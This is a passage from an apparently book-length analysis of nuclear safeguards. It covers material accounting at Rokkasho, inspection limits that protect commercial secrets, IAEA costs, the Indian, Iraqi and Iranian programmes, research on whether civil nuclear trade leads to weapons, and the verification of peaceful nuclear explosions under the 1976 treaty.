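More frequent stocktaking helps, but only up to a point. If the operator closed the books every month, the plant would handle about 667 kg in each period, the standard error would be 6.7 kg, and the smallest detectable sudden loss would be about 22 kg. A thief could still take less than a kilogram a month without being noticed. Adding the monthly figures together helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, and the loss detectable over the year falls to about 76 kg. If the scales are always wrong in the same direction, the errors don't cancel and the figure returns to 263 kg. The real figures would be worse, because these leave out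 the error in measuring the stock itself.

Real plants have lost track of amounts on this scale without anyone stealing them. By 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium had accumulated as dust inside the sealed work cabinets of a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, and the operator had to stop production and recover it. At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe spilled about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell. The fuel contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities. The plutonium never left the building, but the operator did not find the leak until April 2005, months after it began.

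### Rokkasho

Japan built its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, with this problem in mind. The plant can treat 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium, so the calculation above essentially describes it. Construction began in 1993 and the plant was due to open in 1997. The company has since postponed completion more than two dozen times, although it separated several tonnes of plutonium in trials from 2006.

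Since more accurate measurement alone would not be enough, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities added other kinds of evidence. Inspectors checked the pipework against the drawings during construction, before radiation closed some of the rooms. Instruments in the main tanks continuously record the level, density and temperature of the solution, so inspectors can check that the amount leaving one tank reaches the next. The operator can use the same readings to estimate the stock inside the process without stopping the plant, and so draw up provisional accounts at short intervals. An on-site laboratory, which the IAEA shares with Japan's own inspectors, analyses samples that would otherwise have to be sent to Austria. Radiation detectors and cameras monitor the exits and the stores, and inspectors are present whenever the plant is separating plutonium.

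These measures do not change the statistics much. A thief might still hide 50 kg in the annual measurement error, but would also have to draw off the solution without disturbing the tank readings, then carry it past detectors through a wall with no undeclared opening. Measurement error would not hide those steps, so diversion at Rokkasho is much harder than the figure of 263 kg suggests. Nobody can calculate how much harder, because although a statistician can work out the chance that scales will reveal a loss, the chance that a government with years to prepare could find a way round a camera is a matter of judgment.

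The 1946 consultants warned against relying on inspection of nationally owned nuclear plants. They were wrong about most of the industry, since hundreds of nationally owned power reactors operate under inspection with reliable accounting. Their warning holds up better for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which they wanted an international authority to own. Even perfect accounts at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant would not remove the other danger they worried about, which is that Japan owns the plutonium and could keep it if its government decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

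The IAEA will face the same measurement problem next door, where Japan is building a factory to turn the separated plutonium into fuel. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists this plant among the main challenges for the IAEA's inspectors.

### Protecting the operators

Safeguards put foreign officials inside some of the world's most competitive factories, and states worried from the start about what those officials might learn. The IAEA's 1965 rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), required the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. They also barred the agency from asking a state to stop building or running a plant unless the agency's governing board had explicitly decided to do so.

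That did not satisfy West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and was becoming a major exporter of reactors. German manufacturers feared that inspectors from rival countries would take their designs and that inspections would interrupt production. Their American and British competitors would face neither problem, because the treaty exempted the nuclear-weapon states from inspection. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, compared the draft treaty to the Treaty of Versailles, whose limits on German industry were still within living memory.

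In December 1967 the United States and Britain tried to answer the complaint about competition by offering to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA. These offers led to the agreements under which inspectors now visit selected sites in the nuclear-weapon states. The inspections do almost nothing to prevent proliferation, since those states lawfully make weapons at other sites. Their purpose is largely to reassure firms in countries such as Germany and Japan that they are not being singled out.

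West Germany also proposed a different way of inspecting. A group under the physicist Wolf Häfele at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre argued that inspectors should follow only the flow of material. If instruments measured everything that entered and left a section of the plant, inspectors would not need to see the machinery inside. This idea shaped much of the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which a committee in Vienna wrote in 1970 and 1971.

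The result, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, requires safeguards that avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development and avoid undue interference in the operation of its facilities. It repeats the promise to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The more important protections are in the detailed clauses that limit what inspectors can do:

- On routine inspections they may go only to agreed "strategic points", the places where they can obtain the information that is necessary and sufficient to check the accounts.
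- A state may keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and let inspectors study them there.
- It may refuse an individual inspector, and its officials may accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay them.
- The inspectors may not operate the plant themselves. They have to ask the operator to do it.

The agreement also limits how much time inspectors can spend at a plant. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is 30 × √E person-days of routine inspection a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. The limit for a plant of Rokkasho's size is 30 × √8,000, or about 2,700 person-days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large has a limit only twice as high. The limit for a power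 reactor is 50 person-days.

West Germany shares the credit for these limits with Japan and several smaller industrial countries that also wanted them, and the basic promise on secrets was older than the treaty. But the strategic points closely match the Karlsruhe proposal, and the other governments knew the treaty would mean little without West Germany. Bonn signed in 1969 and ratified only in 1975, once the terms were settled. The European Community also wanted its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, to keep its role, and the European Commission (1979) recalled "lengthy and difficult discussions" between Euratom and the IAEA. The two bodies still share the inspections in the European Union.

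Enrichment plants needed a further compromise. Centrifuge designs are among the industry's most valuable secrets and would also help a state build a covert plant, so neither the owners nor the IAEA wanted inspectors to study them closely. But inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium. In the early 1980s the countries that owned or were developing centrifuge plants agreed with the IAEA and Euratom that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls only a limited number of times a year, but at very short notice. Inspectors could then check the pipework without seeing inside a centrifuge, and the operator would not have time to undo any changes before they arrived.

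These rules handled disclosure well but gave the IAEA little chance of finding an undeclared plant. The agency could ask for special inspections at other sites, but rarely did. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed this weakness and led to the Additional Protocol.

### What the system costs

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. In 2023 it carried out 3,136 verifications, and its staff spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of between four and five days per verification. According to an IAEA bulletin, the safeguards department has about 870 people, of whom about 275 are inspectors who regularly travel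 to sites. The rest include the analysts, technicians and laboratory staff who support them.

The IAEA's 2026 budget gives nuclear verification €171.4 million, which is 39 per cent of the agency's operating budget and about €130,000 for each of the roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards. A single large reactor that sells its electricity at €60 per megawatt-hour earns more than €450 million a year, so governments spend less than half of one reactor's annual sales on checking the whole world's civilian nuclear industry. This comparison slightly understates the cost of safeguards because it leaves out what operators and national offices spend on their own nuclear material accounting, and the time plants lose while they take inventory.

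Designers can reduce those costs by planning for inspectors early, providing a place for a camera, a cable for its signal and a clear view of the fuel store. Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, recommends this approach in *Viewpoint* because adding equipment to a finished plant is expensive and disrupts the operator's work. At Rokkasho, installing the equipment after the process cells had become radioactive would have been far harder than installing it during construction.

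The IAEA's funding has not kept up with its work. Member states agreed to keep its budget for 2026 and 2027 at the 2025 figure without adjusting for inflation, which cut €51 million from what the IAEA had proposed for all its activities over the two years. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) calls such budgets real cuts and warns that the amount of material under safeguards continues to grow. Some governments also pay late. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put the unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total due.

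The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, so they continue, but it relies increasingly on voluntary contributions for new methods. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) lists the priorities that need outside support, including better ways to safeguard enrichment plants, small modular reactors and reactors that move by sea.

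## Civil nuclear programmes that led towards weapons

The IAEA accounts only for material that a government declares, and only if that government has agreed to inspection. India had agreed to very little inspection in the 1960s.

### India's research reactor

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, which started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1960. The United States sold India the heavy water that allows such a reactor to run on natural uranium. India promised both suppliers to use their goods only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement provided for inspections.

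In the mid-1960s India opened a plant at Trombay to separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and publicly justified it as preparation for power reactors that would burn plutonium. It kept secret only its decision to build an explosive and its preparations for testing one. On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a device containing about 6 kg of the reactor's plutonium under the Rajasthan desert. The government immediately announced the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

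India's description of its 1974 test as peaceful had legal weight because India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its promise to Canada did not settle whether an explosion could be peaceful. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its help if India used Canadian equipment to make any explosive, but India never accepted that reading of its promise. Canada suspended its aid within days of the test and ended nuclear cooperation in 1976.

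Exporting governments concluded that they needed more tightly worded promises from customers, and inspections to check them. Seven of these governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Zangger Committee already had its trigger list, but France had stayed outside both that committee and the treaty. France did join the new group. The guidelines the group published in 1978 limited sales of listed items to governments that accepted IAEA safeguards on them and formally ruled out using them in any nuclear explosive. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

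The group has no inspectors and cannot compel its members, so its guidelines work only if exporters are willing to lose sales. In the 1970s, that willingness often depended on American pressure. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists proposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. The parties publicly justified all of these exports by the needs of nuclear power. In each case, the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the export or obtaining stricter safeguards.

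The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines at first let a customer keep reactors it had built itself out of inspection. The United States closed that gap for its own exports in 1978 by requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants, and the group followed in 1992. In 2005 President Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the group's guidelines so that India could buy civil nuclear technology. A critique published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the plan a danger to American non-proliferation goals. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule, which India's own nuclear test had helped to bring about. India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and kept the others out. A later assessment in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that the deal mostly achieved its unstated aims, which were closer trade and defence ties between the two countries.

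### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. It declared research reactors and their highly enriched fuel at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad, where inspectors came about twice a year and found the fuel in place. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor on the site that had not yet started up.

After the bombing, Iraq moved to uranium enrichment and declared none of it. Its main method used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had enriched uranium this way in the 1940s and given it up as too expensive, so foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for it. Iraqi engineers also worked on centrifuges, with help from German specialists, and bought machine tools and electronics abroad that no trigger list covered. Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings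 near the ones inspectors visited. IAEA inspectors did not enter these buildings because routine inspections were confined to agreed strategic points.

American analysts missed Iraq's programme partly because they expected a bomb to come from a civil programme. Miller quotes a 1983 CIA report that found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". The agency judged that Iraq could have a weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a sizeable reactor, preferably a power reactor, fairly soon.

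The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and a defector told American officials about the magnets. In June inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Four years later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had also planned to take the highly enriched fuel out of its inspected reactors and make a bomb within months, expecting to finish before the inspectors could react. Allied bombing ended the attempt, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. The accounts of the declared material had been accurate throughout, but by Miller's estimate Iraq had been a few years from a rudimentary weapon.

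Governments responded in two stages. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list, covering dual-use goods such as precision machine tools, and the IAEA asked states to submit designs for new plants as soon as they decided to build them. Previously, states could submit designs as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. More than 140 states have since brought the protocol into force.

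As well as its nuclear material, a state with the protocol must declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even if it uses no uranium), its workshops that make centrifuge parts, its exports of listed equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can check these declarations at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. The protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets. It also forbids the IAEA from checking declarations mechanically or systematically, a limit industrial states wanted as a guard against constant visits.

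Environmental sampling made the wider access more useful. An enrichment plant releases traces of uranium that are too small to affect the material accounts but settle on floors, pipes and clothes. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. If the operator declares enrichment to 4 per cent, the plant should not have particles at 60 per cent on its walls. The method suits commercial plants because it shows how far the operator has enriched uranium but reveals very little about how the centrifuges work.

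### Iran's enrichment plants

In 2002 Iran's declared programme consisted mainly of a research reactor in Tehran, a nuclear research centre at Isfahan and an unfinished power station at Bushehr. That August an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the country was building secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) connects the hidden work to the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons programme at the time.

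Building the plant at Natanz was arguably lawful, because Iran still worked under the old 180-day rule and no uranium had arrived. Iran's breach was failing to report uranium it had imported from China in 1991, some of which it used to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran had refurbished the rooms by the time inspectors took samples there in 2003, but their swabs still picked up enriched uranium that Iran had not accounted for in its declarations. Iran attributed this to second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA later traced much of the highly enriched material to Pakistan.

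The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. After the report, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had followed voluntarily since late 2003, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2009 Iran declared another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before Western leaders announced that their intelligence services had found it.

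Iran insisted on its right to enrich uranium under Article IV. By the time serious negotiations began, the main worry had shifted from a hidden plant to the possibility that Iran would enrich openly until it was a few weeks or months from a bomb, then expel the inspectors. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015, addressed this risk by limiting the size of the declared programme. Iran accepted the limits and the Additional Protocol in exchange for relief from sanctions.

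| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | up to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz | 15 years |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | at least 12 months | 10 years |

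The limits had to work together, as a rough calculation shows. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of uranium-235 (25 kg) at 90 per cent takes about 5,360 units from natural uranium, if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in its waste. Iran's first-generation centrifuges managed roughly 0.9 units a year each, so the 5,060 permitted machines could do about 4,550. The permitted 300 kg of enriched uranium already represented some 940 units of work:

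(5,360 − 940) ÷ 4,550 ≈ 0.97 years

A stock of about a tonne of low-enriched uranium would have reduced the remaining work to about 1,300 separative work units, which the same centrifuges could have finished in three to four months. Cutting the number of centrifuges without also cutting the stock would therefore have achieved little.

A country can accept a limit this tight only if it does not plan to enrich the fuel for its own power reactors. A large power reactor needs roughly 120,000 separative work units a year, enough to make about 22 bombs, and the plant Iran was permitted could have met less than 4 per cent of that. Russia supplied Bushehr's fuel, so Iran lost little electricity.

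The deal also let inspectors monitor earlier stages of the supply chain than any previous agreement had. They could monitor Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its production of centrifuge parts for 20. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, a fixed procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. Critics objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Some also thought Iran could cheat at a secret site.

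The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports showed Iran still keeping to the limits for a time afterwards. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded them one after another. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April, a level not ordinarily used in power reactors. All of this took place at declared plants, and the inspectors reported it as it happened.

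### A stockpile nobody can find

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran told the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Strikes in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, also hit nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

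The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing started. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent. The estimate has not changed since, because inspectors have had no access to the material. In its September 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA acknowledged that it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location.

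By mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the plants bombed in 2025. The IAEA had not seen the new Isfahan plant either. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network there, though one senior diplomat said its location was unknown. Iran says it remains committed to safeguards but cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

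That may be an excuse, but it is also an unusually severe case of the disclosure problem, since an inspector who confirms where the uranium is also identifies a target. The strikes set back Iran's known capacity to enrich and deprived other governments of their best information about what remained. Outsiders can no longer calculate breakout time. Because the 60 per cent material needs so little further enrichment, breakout time depends on whether Iran can reach that material and whether it has even a few working centrifuges that nobody has found.

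### Did permitted commerce spread the bomb?

Many more countries have bought reactors than have tried to build a bomb, so three cases of civil programmes leading towards weapons cannot show whether civil trade makes weapons more likely. Political scientists have tested this on much larger sets of countries, with conflicting results.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one state offered nuclear technology, materials or know-how to another for peaceful purposes. In a statistical analysis, Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Training scientists and supplying research or power reactors raised the likelihood, as did supplying sensitive equipment. Fuhrmann concluded that no form of assistance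 is proliferation-proof.

Fuhrmann argues that civil nuclear help makes a bomb cheaper to build, and that a later crisis then makes building one tempting. On the blog Page 99 Test (2012), he gives the example of Iran, to which the United States sold the Tehran research reactor and small "hot cells" (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in the 1960s. He also accepts that Germany and Japan built large nuclear industries, partly with foreign help, without pursuing weapons.

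Miller examined nuclear power programmes specifically, using data on whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000 and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year.

| Status in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25 per cent | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17 per cent | 592 |
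| None operating or under construction | 0.20 per cent | 5,418 |
| Operating or under construction | 0.51 per cent | 780 |

When Miller also counts reactors under construction, the risk of starting a weapons programme is more than twice as high for countries with nuclear energy programmes as for those without. But this comparison rests on very few events, roughly four programme starts in 780 country-years against eleven in 5,418, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Richer and more industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs, so Miller ran nine regression models, most of them with controls for wealth, industry or political circumstances. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower likelihood of seeking weapons in seven of them, but Miller could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In one model that controlled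 for wealth and industry, the odds of seeking a bomb were 40 per cent higher for countries with energy programmes and about seven times as high for countries with a substantial industrial base.

Miller acknowledges that with so few cases the tests have limited power. They are good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one. The comparison of countries that pursued weapons rests on even fewer cases. Four of the nine with an energy programme got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. Moving North Korea into the first group changes the rates to 50 per cent with a programme and 28.5 per cent without.

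Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but also attracts attention and creates dependence on foreign suppliers. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons work of countries with power reactors 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for countries without them. They were not much more accurate about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those countries' weapons work far more often. Declassification may also have skewed the sample. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had an energy programme and 8.9 per cent of the years when they did not.

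Taiwan's dependence on the United States gave Washington leverage over its nuclear programme. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present argued for accepting American demands, because nuclear power would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan was also an ally that relied on the United States for its defence, and Miller treats it as an easy case for the theory.

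Much of the disagreement comes from what the two scholars count. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for research and training. Miller counts power reactors on which construction at least began, and points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. India's test used plutonium from a research reactor, and Iraq's Osirak was also a research reactor. Iraq therefore appears in Miller's data as a country without an energy programme, although foreign civil assistance had given it trained scientists and highly enriched fuel. Both findings can be right, since spreading nuclear skills and research equipment may raise the risk while going on to build a nuclear power industry adds little to it.

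A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so an agreement may result from that ambition rather than cause it. Sweden planned its early nuclear programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons, but it ended up relying on American technology and fuel, which gave the United States a way to discourage it from building a bomb.

Miller's restraints also depend on policy. France built the bomb alongside its power programme before the United States had a firm policy of stopping other countries from doing so, and faced no American sanctions. India and Pakistan did face sanctions in the late 1970s, until Washington waived them for other strategic reasons. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Miller warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry weakens the leverage that came with selling reactors and fuel. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*,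 a 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security and another Washington think tank, predicts that sanctions will lose force as well, as countries find ways round them and American financial dominance erodes.

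## Nuclear explosions for civil engineering

In the 1950s American weapons scientists proposed a civilian industry that would use nuclear explosives. These released a great deal of energy for their price, and the scientists thought engineers could use them to dig harbours and canals, or to shatter rock deep underground and free the gas inside. In June 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, announced a programme to try this and called it Plowshare, after the biblical swords beaten into ploughshares.

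### What the explosions achieved

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history, lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973, with 35 detonations. The early plans were mostly for excavation. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted to blast out a harbour in Alaska with five bombs, and from 1965 a presidential commission studied a new sea-level canal to replace the Panama Canal. The largest cratering test, Sedan, had a yield of 104 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT). The programme produced no harbour or canal, and the excavation work ended in the early 1970s.

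Gas extraction advanced further because gas companies took part. Three tests in New Mexico and Colorado broke up dense rock that released little gas on its own. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program*, the first test raised output six- to eightfold but left too much tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the gas. By 1974 the gas experiments had cost about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that. Companies were already developing ways to fracture rock with high-pressure fluid instead.

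The Soviet programme was much larger. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, excluding tests to develop the explosives.

| Use | Explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic surveys of the deep crust | 39 | data that geologists were still using in the 1990s |
| Storage caverns | 25 | the gas industry used many of them |
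| Making heavy elements | 13 | little prospect of competing with reactors |
| Oil extraction | 12 | output up 40 to 80 per cent where results are known |
| Reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 | one reservoir in use, canal abandoned |
| Gas extraction | 9 | one field became commercially viable |
| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 | four wells sealed |
| Other | 9 | mostly one or two trials each |

Sealing burning gas wells was the clearest success. One well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan had burned for almost three years, losing 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. In 1966 engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of it, at a depth of about 1,500 metres, and set off a 30-kiloton bomb. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out after 23 seconds.

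Other results were poorer. Nearly half the cavities at two salt sites failed. At one oilfield near Perm, radioactive contamination reportedly spread to some 65 wells, and local refineries refused to take the oil. Nordyke, who had directed an arms control centre at Livermore, still considers the oil work and the seismic surveys worth their cost, but the Russian authorities have published only a small part of the data.

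The most ambitious Soviet plan was a canal to carry water from the Pechora river, which flows to the Arctic, through the Kama to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Engineers proposed to dig 65 kilometres of it with several hundred nuclear charges, for a third to a half of the usual cost. In a 1971 trial they set off three 15-kiloton charges placed in a row. The wet soil slumped, leaving a trench 700 metres long but only 10 to 15 metres deep.

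### A tool that tests itself

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958, the American delegation asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions. But any such explosion also tests a weapon design. Canal builders need an explosive that produces little fallout, so nearly all its energy must come from fusion. Learning to build one also teaches designers about thermonuclear weapons. The Department of Energy lists 15 of the 27 Plowshare tests as experiments to develop devices.

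Observers at the site could not solve this problem. They could confirm that a hole was in the right place and that a canal was really under construction. But, as Nordyke explains, the explosion's yield or a few specks of debris could show the designers that a new idea worked, and only they would know what the idea was.

Negotiators considered two main ways to stop countries using engineering explosions to develop weapons. The first was for each country to put existing bombs into an international store before the ban began and use only those for engineering. Designers would learn nothing new, but engineers would be left with the dirty explosives of 1958. The second was for each side to open its devices to the other. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed Plowshare, told Congress that this was possible but "would give away a lot of information". Soviet negotiators asked for full blueprints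 as well as inspection of the inside of the device. The United States accepted in March 1961, but the talks collapsed the following January. Disclosure was an unusually severe problem here because a government could prove its honesty only by revealing its bomb design to a rival.

The 1963 treaty that moved nuclear testing underground did not exempt peaceful explosions. It also prohibited any underground explosion that sent radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, and an explosion that digs a crater releases some debris. In January 1965 the first Soviet peaceful explosion, a 140-kiloton charge in a dry river bed in Kazakhstan, made a reservoir that farmers still used for cattle decades later. About a fifth of the explosion's radioactivity escaped into the air, and the United States and Japan detected some of it over Japan. The United States complained, the Soviet Union said the leak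 was insignificant, and the matter lapsed.

### From Article V to the 1976 treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. To win over reluctant governments such as those of Argentina, Brazil and India, the United States proposed Article V, and the Soviet Union readily agreed. Under it, the nuclear-weapon states would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to other parties without discrimination. A customer would buy the excavation, and the supplier would keep control of the nuclear device.

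Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to give countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without spreading bomb designs, but no country used the arrangement. The United States studied several projects with other countries, and none went ahead. India attended the IAEA's technical meetings on peaceful nuclear explosions and later called its own 1974 nuclear test peaceful.

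The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit had little to do with verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, until the defence secretary insisted on 150.

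The limit on weapon tests would have had little effect if either side could set off a larger bomb elsewhere and claim it was for civil engineering. The Soviet negotiators wanted a higher limit for peaceful explosions, perhaps 400 to 600 kilotons, and the two sides gave themselves until the spring of 1976 to settle the matter. In May 1976 they signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which covered every nuclear explosion outside the weapon test sites.

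The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty limited single explosions to 150 kilotons, the same limit the Threshold Test Ban Treaty set for weapon tests. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a briefing for allied governments, explains that the negotiators had found no way to allow larger ones without giving weapon designers an advantage. Several charges fired together could total 1,500 kilotons, a concession to Soviet plans for a canal, although the canal's engineers had proposed firing up to 3,000 kilotons at a time. An agreed statement added that testing a new explosive was not a peaceful use and had to take place at a weapon test site.

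Weapons tests and civil explosions had the same 150-kiloton limit, which made the exemption much easier to police. Each side could lawfully test weapons up to that yield at its own test sites, so it had little to gain by disguising such a test as engineering, and inspectors mainly had to check the yield.

### Checking the yield without seeing the bomb

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* gives the original rules, which were stricter for higher planned total yields.

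| Planned total yield | What the other side could expect |
|---|---|
| Any | purpose, place, date, yield and type of rock, at least 90 days before workers placed the explosive, and the results afterwards |
| Over 50 kilotons | the yield, position and depth of each charge |
| Over 75 kilotons | a detailed description of the geology |
| Over 100 kilotons | at least 180 days' notice and, if both sides thought it necessary, observers |
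| Over 150 kilotons | observers by right, who could measure each charge |
| Over 500 kilotons | a network of seismographs around the site |

Distant seismographs could do most of the monitoring for explosions below 150 kilotons. Groups of charges were harder to monitor because their signals merged, so one oversized bomb could go undetected. The observers could therefore have an electrical sensor placed in the same hole as each bomb to measure how fast the shock wave travelled through the surrounding rock, which depends on the yield. For a 150-kiloton charge, the sensor would reach to about 16 metres from the bottom of the bomb's canister. The local seismographs were meant to detect any undeclared bomb fired alongside the declared ones.

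The observers could not look inside the canister or see design documents or firing equipment. A project with ten charges at the maximum yield could have at most twenty observers, and the host could assign them escorts. Neither side could publish what it learned about the project without the other's consent, which gave commercial information some protection.

The host also had to be sure that the visitors' instruments measured nothing else. At least 150 days before workers placed the explosive, the visitors sent a sample set of instruments for the host's engineers to study. They later delivered two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose one for them to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion. The chosen set had duplicate recorders, and the two sides drew lots to decide which recorder the visitors took home. Only the host's staff could take photographs,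 using instant cameras that the visitors supplied, and each side received a print.

In the 1976 treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to on-site observers, which the State Department called "a singular breakthrough". The observers would visit only sites that the Soviet authorities had chosen and announced months in advance, so the treaty required much less of the Soviet Union than the inspections Khrushchev had refused in 1963.

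### Fourteen years without ratification

Neither country fired a peaceful explosion large enough to require observers. Plowshare had stopped testing in 1973, Soviet interest in the canal was fading, and most Soviet charges were between 2 and 20 kilotons. The measuring method was tried at weapon test sites. The White House (1988) announced that Soviet and American scientists would each measure an explosion at the other country's site that August and September.

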